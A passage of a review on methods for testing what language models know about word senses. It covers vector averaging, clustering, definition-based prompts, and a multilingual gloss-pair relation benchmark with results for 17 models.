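Using example sentences raised scores slightly on average. On the relation task, the gain was no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same classifier. The classifier scored 0.473 in English with random vectors, so much of its score came from its training pairs and not from BERT. Vulić and colleagues report that averaged vectors also did better on similarity and analogies, and that 100 sentences were barely better than 10. The gains were larger with a multilingual BERT model, whose translation score rose from 0.217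 to 0.277 with 10 sentences.

Isolated words, however, did better in all four translation pairs that included Russian. For English and Russian, they scored 0.488, compared with 0.461 for 10 sentences. But in finding documents, English and Russian gained more from sentences than any other pair, rising from 0.106 to 0.161 with 100 sentences.

When a word's vectors were averaged over many sentences, BERT's scores mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. The claim by Cao and colleagues that example sentences harm performance is based only on prompts, so these results limit how widely it applies. With averaging, a sentence affects only the word's vector, and each sentence has less influence.

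However, the gains don't show that using sentences resolved any ambiguity, because averaging merges the senses again. The choice of text may even have hidden some senses, since the English, German and Finnish sentences came from European Parliament proceedings, where a "chair" is probably more often a person than a piece of furniture.

### Several vectors per word

Chronis and Erk (2020), in *When is a bishop not like a rook?*, argued that a single vector can't represent a word in every comparison. When people compare "bishop" with "rook", they think of chess, but when they compare it with "rabbi", they think of religion. Chronis and Erk therefore took up to 100 sentences per word from the British National Corpus, ran them through BERT and sorted each word's vectors into clusters with K-means. They compared two words by their closest pair of centres:

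MaxSim(w, v) = the largest cosine between any centre of w and any centre of v.

In the example above, suppose "racket" has the single vector (2, 9). Its cosine with the overall average for "bat" is 0.84. Its cosines with the two centres are 0.32 and 0.99, so MaxSim, the larger of the two, is 0.99. The second word therefore determines which sense of "bat" is used, much as "purple" does for "orange" in a prompt. Chronis and Erk also tried averaging the cosines over all pairs of centres, which gives 0.66 here, but MaxSim always did better.

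They compared the results with people's ratings of word pairs, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order. On SimLex-999, a set of 999 pairs rated for similarity, the best correlation was 0.608, with five clusters. The best earlier result from a language model with one vector per word was 0.550, but it came from a different model, XLNet, so clustering may not explain the whole difference.

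Chronis and Erk also tested relatedness, which is high for "car" and "gasoline" although the two aren't similar. On this test, clustering improved BERT's results in its last four layers but made them worse in most of the earlier ones. A word's vectors depend more on context in the later layers, so averaging them there mixes vectors that differ more. This may be why Vulić and colleagues, who used averages, got their best single-layer results from the first five layers.

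No single number of clusters, K, suits every word. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) reused these clusters to predict the features that people associate with words, but fixed K at five, so K-means produces five centres whether a word has one sense or twelve. Chronis and Erk avoided choosing a single K by pooling the centres from every K from one to nine, which worked about as well as the best single value. But this gives each word 1 + 2 + ... + 9 = 45 centres, and so 2,025 possible matches for each pair of words.

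With so many candidates, some match is likely to be close even if the words have little in common. Chronis and Erk suspect that this is why results got slightly worse when K was too high. In a relation probe, such matches would raise the scores of wrong pairs too. A tester should therefore check that using the best match raises the scores of correct pairs more than those of wrong ones.

### The category word "tools"

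If clustering helps by separating a word's senses, ambiguous words should benefit most from it. In *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*, Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in judgments of how typical something is of its category.

They took 300 Wikipedia sentences for each word and ranked the members of a category by their similarity to the category word, once with BERT's averaged vectors and once with MaxSim, pooling the centres from every K up to 15. They compared both rankings with human rankings from young adults and older adults in a 2005 study and from the participants in a 1975 study.

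| Human ratings | All categories, average | All categories, best match | "Tools", average | "Tools", best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults, 2005 | 0.428 | 0.473 | 0.160 | 0.366 |
| Older adults, 2005 | 0.405 | 0.451 | 0.257 | 0.318 |
| Participants, 1975 | 0.298 | 0.386 | 0.040 | 0.086 |

The best match did better overall in all three groups. With the young adults' ratings, the gain was largest for "tools", the category word with the most WordNet senses (eight). Renner and colleagues see this as evidence that the gain came from separating senses.

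The evidence is rather thin. The large gain for "tools" appears only with the young adults' ratings. With the older adults' ratings, four of the other ten categories gained more than "tools", although the BERT vectors were the same. Among the young adults, "animals" and "fruits" both gained 0.096, although the category word has one listed sense for "animals" and five for "fruits". Three categories got worse: musical instruments, insects and clothes.

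The pattern did not appear in their second method either, which used WordNet instead of BERT. It measures how close two senses are, giving more weight to specific shared categories than to broad ones. Taking the closest pair of senses instead of averaging over all pairs raised the correlation for young adults from 0.152 to 0.467. But the gain was largest for "animals" (0.517) and second-smallest for "tools" (0.155).

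One likely reason is that the category's members are ambiguous too. "Animal" may have one sense, but averaging the vectors for "bat" still mixes in the sports equipment sense. Renner and colleagues also looked at how many senses the members have and found no clear trend. Clustering improved the match with human judgments, but it's uncertain how much of the improvement came from separating senses.

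### What else the clusters can reflect

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, cites evidence that a word's vectors form distinct clusters matching its senses. Chronis and Erk found this for some words, including "asylum", which had separate clusters for political refuge and for an institution. But their three clusters for "river" reflected different uses more than different senses: the natural feature, names such as "the River Doon", and uses before another noun, as in "river dolphin".

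Such clusters can still be useful. For "lion", one cluster contained names such as the Red Lion pub and another the idiom "the lion's share", so neither distorted the comparison with other animals. People rated the similarity of "cat" and "lion" at 6.75 out of 10. The predicted rating was 5.79 with one vector per word and 6.33 with seven clusters. However, the cluster of "cat" that gave the best match had no obvious interpretation.

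Clustering can split one sense into several clusters because a word's vectors vary considerably from sentence to sentence, even when the word keeps the same sense. Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, measured this variation with sense-labelled sentences. They averaged the cosines between vectors of the same word in the same sense and compared the result with the average for random words.

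| Model | Same word and sense | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenseBERT | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| BERT | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The difference is more informative than the first column because GPT-2's final vectors are nearly all alike. SenseBERT, which also learned to predict WordNet's broad sense categories, had the largest difference. In BERT, the vectors for one sense of "pictorial" had an average cosine of only 0.384 between sentences, lower than the figure for random words. K-means could easily divide such a sense into several clusters.

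Vectors of the same sense were more alike in short sentences than in long ones. For BERT, the difference between same-sense words and random words was also larger at the start of a sentence (0.422) than in later positions (about 0.2). This doesn't mean that the first word's sense is clearer, because BERT's vectors were less accurate for first words in a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. They gave the right answer 53.5% of the time when the word came first in both sentences, compared with 67.9% in all other cases. For example, "raise" had almost the same vector at the start of two sentences in which it meant different things.

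A cluster could therefore consist of uses in which the word opens the sentence. Putting quotation marks around each sentence, so that the word was no longer the first item, raised the 53.5% to 61.9%. The risk is fairly small for nouns, because only 3% of the labelled nouns came first. A tester can add a short opening such as "She said:" to every sentence, or leave out sentences that begin with the target word.

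Rare senses are harder to detect. If a sense accounts for one use in 100, a random sample of 100 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Even if the sample includes the sense once or twice, K-means may put those uses in a larger cluster. Collecting more sentences makes the sample less likely to miss the sense, but K-means won't necessarily give it its own cluster.

The centres also come without labels, so the tester has to work out what each one represents. A small set of sense-labelled sentences would help. If the labelled animal uses of "bat" fall mostly into one cluster and the sports uses into another, the clusters follow the senses. If both uses are spread over all the clusters, the clusters follow something else.

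### Word vectors from causal models

Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, applied averaging to five much larger causal models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, and to five bidirectional models. They took each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and from an average over 50 sentences of web text. They then used a linear probe on the vectors to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete people find them.

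Both kinds of context gave better results than isolated words on every property. They raised the median score by 0.112, on a scale where 1 would mean that the probe explained all the variation beyond what it explained with shuffled ratings. Averaging over sentences did better than using the question, but Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the difference may not justify processing 50 sentences per word. The best vectors never came from the last layer.

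*One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) uses even shorter contexts, prompts such as "meaning: dog", with models built to represent texts as vectors. It reports benefits similar to those of averaging. Neither this kind of prompt nor the question above indicates which sense is meant, so each gives one vector for "bat", and the tester can't control which sense that vector reflects.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, also averaged each word's vectors over 50 sentences. They did this in eight causal models to compare the vectors with the models' answers in word-association tasks. Before comparing words, they subtracted the average vector of the whole vocabulary from each word's vector, which addresses the problem seen in GPT-2. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first number. Subtracting their average,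 (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

Subtracting the average can't add context that the model hasn't processed. In "The bat flew out of the cave", a causal model's vector for "bat" can't reflect "flew", which shows which sense is meant. Clusters from such a model may therefore separate senses less well than BERT's, unless the tester chooses sentences in which the clues come before the ambiguous word. The 50 vectors that Tikhomirova and Wulff average for each word would be enough for a first test, and a tester could cluster them without running the model again.

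## Replacing the word with its definition

A definition specifies which sense is meant before the test, whereas averaging and clustering leave the tester to find out afterwards which sense a vector represents. The tester can add the definition to the word, as in "bat (a flying mammal)", or give the model only the definition. Using only the definition removes the ambiguous word, but then the test no longer shows directly what the model associates with that word.

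### Short labels beside the word

Psychologists already use the first form with people. *The Glasgow Norms* contain ratings of 5,553 English words on nine scales, such as how concrete or familiar a word is. For 379 ambiguous words, some participants saw the word alone ("toast") and others saw it with a label ("toast (bread)" or "toast (speech)"). If "toast" alone gets nearly the same ratings as "toast (bread)", most people probably took it to mean the food. A tester could give a model the same three versions to find which sense it favours by default.

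*A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* takes labels of this kind from another set of norms, which lists the features people associate with things. It uses the labels to match sentences with features, but doesn't give them to the model. For example, it matches 52 sentences about the animal "bat" with one list of features and 51 about the baseball "bat" with another. SemCor had too few examples of these words.

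In a probe for hypernyms, a label can reveal the answer. "A bat (animal) is a ..." tests almost nothing, because the model can copy "animal" from the brackets. "Bat (cave)" would select the same sense without naming a category, though "cave" is still a hint.

### What a full definition adds

In 2024, Tseng and colleagues put a definition of the word before a relation prompt when they tested Pythia and GPT-3. This is similar to putting an example sentence before the question, but a definition is about the word's meaning, so it should be less likely to make the model continue with a story.

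In *TaxoLLaMA*, Moskvoretskii, Neminova and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 to supply hypernyms for WordNet words given with their definitions. For example, the expected answer for "tiger (large feline of forests in most of Asia ...)" was "big cat". They warn that leaving out the definitions can lower performance, but they give no scores of their own for words without definitions.

The closest comparison is in a longer article by some of the same researchers, *Large Language Models for Creation, Enrichment and Evaluation of Taxonomic Graphs* (Moskvoretskii, Nikishina and colleagues, 2025). They marked the sense with its WordNet code ("dog.n.01" is the first noun sense of "dog"), a list of its synonyms, or its definition. The table gives mean reciprocal rank for a version of Llama 2 trained with each.

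| Task | Test items | Code | Synonyms | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the hypernym | 364 | 0.267 | 0.293 | 0.494 |
| Name the hyponyms | 828 | 0.099 | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| Name the term between a hypernym and a hyponym | 35 | 0.262 | 0.329 | 0.436 |
| Name a hyponym that two terms share | 47 | 0.239 | 0.218 | 0.234 |

Definitions nearly doubled the score for hypernyms, but probably not only because they made the word's sense clear. A definition that starts with "large feline" also nearly gives the model the answer, "big cat". If the clearer sense were the main benefit, the score for hyponyms should have risen a lot too, since "dog" is just as ambiguous when the question is about kinds of dog. It rose by only 0.024, and a list of synonyms did equally well.

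The codes are also a poor substitute for a bare word. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried them in the 2024 study, the model attached the same number to every hypernym it produced, which lowered its score. Definitions may therefore do better partly because the model handles codes badly.

Slight evidence suggests that definitions also helped with ambiguity. Three experts sorted the test items into common words and specialised or rare ones. With codes, the hypernym score was 0.055 lower for the common words than for the others, but with definitions it was 0.006 higher. Clearer senses could explain this change, but the definitions of common words may also be easier to understand. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that disambiguation isn't the key problem, because neither synonyms nor definitions changed the worst scores much.

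A wrong definition can also cause an error. When a test set had no definitions, TaxoLLaMA took them from Wikidata or generated them with ChatGPT. "Advance directive status" was given the definition of a do-not-resuscitate order. Such cases seem uncommon. ChatGPT also classified the errors, and it attributed at most 4% of them to bad definitions in any of the nine test sets.

ChatGPT was instructed to define paired words together, using one to clarify the other. With "spade" and "card", this should produce a definition of the playing card rather than the garden tool. But a definition written this way may state the relation that the model being tested is supposed to recognise. Even with this help, that model gave "spade is a type of card" a poor score.

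### "Night" and "day" without the words

"Night" is the opposite of "day" in one sense of "day" and part of it in another, so a tester who asks only about the words can't tell which answer is right.

*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka, 2026) replaces both words with definitions. The prompt contains the definitions of sense A and sense B, and the model answers with a digit from 1 to 5 to indicate whether B is a hypernym, hyponym, antonym, holonym (the whole) or meronym (a part) of A. The model then gets the same two definitions in the opposite order.

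The two answers count only if they are consistent. If "animal" is the more general term in one answer, "bird" must be the more specific term in the other. The table shows this check for the glosses of "bird" and "animal".

| A is "bird", B is "animal" | A is "animal", B is "bird" | Combined answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypernym | hyponym | hypernym | yes |
| hypernym | hypernym | none, because the answers conflict | no |
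| hyponym | hypernym | hyponym | no |
| antonym | antonym | antonym | no |

A model scores no points for consistency alone, as the last two rows show. The test excludes synonyms because WordNet gives them a shared gloss, so the model would get the same text twice.

Cao and colleagues took their senses from Cygnet, which combines more than 40 wordnets for different languages. They kept 3,069 pairs of senses with glosses in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish and Japanese. Of these, 2,332 are a sense and its hypernym, 659 are a part and its whole, and 78 are opposites. Each gloss in a pair can be in any of the five languages, which gives 25 versions of the pair.

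They also removed pairs whose two glosses were identical, since nobody could have told the senses apart, and pairs in which a gloss contained a word for the sense it defines, in any of the five languages. "Chrysanthemum" was removed because its English gloss mentions the genus *Chrysanthemum*. If such glosses had been kept, the input might have contained both words of a pair, and a model could have answered from how often they occur together in text.

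As described, the filter checks a gloss for names of its own sense but not of the other sense, so the definition of a particular bird could still contain the word "bird". To use that clue, the model would have to match the other gloss, which doesn't contain "bird", to birds in general. The clue is still some help, so the low scores for hypernyms are perhaps more surprising than they first appear.

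### How 17 models did

The models included 15 with downloadable weights, from about 3 billion to 122 billion parameters, and two from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Cao and colleagues tested them in July 2026, first with instructions only and then with five solved examples, one for each possible answer. They scored the models with F1 and compared them with two baselines, random guessing that followed the proportions of the relations in the data and a small neural network trained on vectors of the glosses.

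Each cell in the table shows the score without examples, followed by the score with five. The overall figure is the average score across the three relations.

| Model | Antonyms | Hypernyms | Holonyms | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.72 / 0.46 | 0.72 / 0.51 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.48 / 0.33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.44 / 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.44 / 0.48 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.43 / 0.41 |
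| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.55 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.01 / 0.06 | 0.35 / 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.36 / 0.54 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.02 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.46 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.45 / 0.47 | 0.15 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.15 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.05 / 0.31 | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.11 |
| Neural baseline | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Random baseline | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

No model reached 0.5 overall. In each setting (no examples and five examples), only eight of the 17 models did significantly better than random guessing. One model beat the neural baseline when given no examples, and two did when given five. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones from the same family, and adding examples significantly raised the overall score of only eight models.

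The neural baseline had an advantage because it was trained on about two thirds of the pairs and tested on the rest, while the language models were given at most five solved pairs. None of the senses in its test pairs appeared in its training pairs, so it couldn't just memorise them. Its score is good evidence that the glosses contain enough information to recognise many of the relations, but it doesn't show that a small network captures more about word meaning than GPT-5.6.

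The overall score is also sensitive to a few items. Each relation counts for a third of the score, so the 78 pairs of opposites carry as much weight as the 2,332 pairs with a hypernym. The significance tests compare scores across the 25 language combinations, which all use the same senses, so they show that a difference holds in translation but are weaker evidence that it would hold for a new set of opposites.

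The language of the glosses had little effect on the scores of the seven models that beat random guessing in both settings. For each model, the standard deviation across language combinations was less than 20% of the average score. This could partly be because definitions are similar in form across the five languages, averaging 10 to 13 words in each. The Japanese glosses are also translations from English.

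### Favourite answers

The next table divides the results by what went wrong. It gives averages over all 17 models, without examples.

| Relation | Both orders right | One order right | Consistent but wrong | Wrong and inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 50% | 21% | 1% | 28% |
| Hypernyms | 22% | 39% | 13% | 27% |
| Holonyms | 3% | 18% | 27% | 52% |

The models would have scored much higher on hypernyms if the test had asked about each pair in only one order. On average, they answered correctly in both orders for 22% of the pairs and in just one order for 39%, so about 42% (22% + 39%/2) of their individual answers were right.

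When a model got only one order right for hypernyms, it usually gave the same label both times (68% of cases without examples and 74% with them). Cao and colleagues think the models may have limited knowledge of the relation's direction. They argue that general sensitivity to prompt order can't explain the repeated labels, because it would make the answers change when the glosses are swapped.

A preference for one label could explain it, though. Every pair appears in both orders, so a perfect model would answer "hypernym" and "hyponym" about 38% of the time each. Without examples, Qwen3.5 122B answered "hyponym" 68% of the time and "hypernym" 20%. GPT-5.6 Luna was more balanced, with 40% "hyponym" and 52% "hypernym", but after the five examples it moved to 58% and 23%, and its hypernym score fell from 0.72 to 0.51. All the questions used the same five sense pairs as examples, so a different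 set might have had a different effect.

Under the rule for combining answers, a model that always answers "hypernym" gets every hypernym pair wrong, because the second answer should be "hyponym", but a model that always answers "antonym" gets every antonym pair right. EuroMoE chose "antonym" 93% of the time. Its F1 on antonyms was only 0.05 because F1 takes its many wrong "antonym" answers into account, but the 50% in the table includes the pairs it got right by luck.

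Several models still had high F1 scores on antonyms, even though they saw neither word and so couldn't rely on how often opposites occur together. Cao and colleagues suggest that opposites are alike in most respects and differ in one, and that a model may notice this contrast without working out which sense is broader or which contains the other. This could also explain why more than half of the models' consistent but wrong answers for hypernym pairs were "antonym".

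Holonym scores were near zero partly because models hardly ever used the part and whole labels. These labels were correct for about 21% of the questions, but GPT-5.6 Luna chose them only about 2% of the time, possibly because "holonym" and "meronym" are rare words. Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting the instructions in plain English for Gemma 4 26B, but its accuracy hardly changed (0.434 with the technical terms and 0.437 without).

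That check used one model and gave a single accuracy figure. If the questions had the same mix as the main test, about three quarters of them concerned hypernyms, so an improvement on parts and wholes might not have shown in the overall figure. The check would be more convincing if it were repeated with GPT-5.6 Luna, which has a clear problem with these labels, and if results for the part and whole questions were reported separately.

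Some low scores come from how the models answered rather than from word meaning. Any answer other than a digit from 1 to 5 counted as wrong. Without examples, Gemma 4 12B gave a valid digit only 19% of the time, and Marco-Nano gave one 224 times in about 153,000 questions. With examples, Marco-Nano always gave a digit, but 92% of the time it was the digit for "hyponym".

### The missing word

In the gloss task, unlike the methods that keep the word, the tester knows which two senses the question is about, and the model can't fall back on a more frequent sense of "day". But a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have used the same knowledge if given the word "day". The model could work out from the two definitions that one period contains the other, as a person could from the definitions of two unfamiliar terms.

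A wrong answer is hard to interpret too, because the model has to understand two terse definitions, compare them, pick the right technical label and do all this consistently in both orders. *SemBench* (2026) tests the first of these steps on its own, by checking whether a model can move between a word's definition and an example of its use. A tester could similarly begin by asking the model which word each definition describes. If it can't identify "night" from its definition, its answer about "night" and "day" reveals little about what it knows of either word.

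The tester could also present the same senses as words alone, words with glosses, and glosses alone. If a model did well with words and glosses but badly with glosses alone, the missing words would be the likely cause. If it did badly in both cases, the problem would more likely be the labels or the relation itself. The glosses would need to avoid naming the answer, or the model might do well just by reading it there.

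Human scores would help show how hard the task is, but Cao and colleagues didn't collect any. They point out that few people could compare a Greek definition with a Japanese one. A test in English alone would be much easier to arrange, and would show whether an ordinary reader can tell a part from a hyponym by its dictionary definition. The models may have had an advantage over people, since WordNet's glosses are public and could have been in their training data.

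All 17 models had to answer without reasoning first. Cao and colleagues chose this because some of the models can't reason before answering, and because reasoning would make it harder to separate knowledge of relations from reasoning ability. This is sensible for comparing what models can retrieve directly. In ordinary use, however, a current model can often write out its reasoning first, and could then detect that it had called each of two senses a hypernym of the other. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well such a model would classify the same pairs if it reasoned first.
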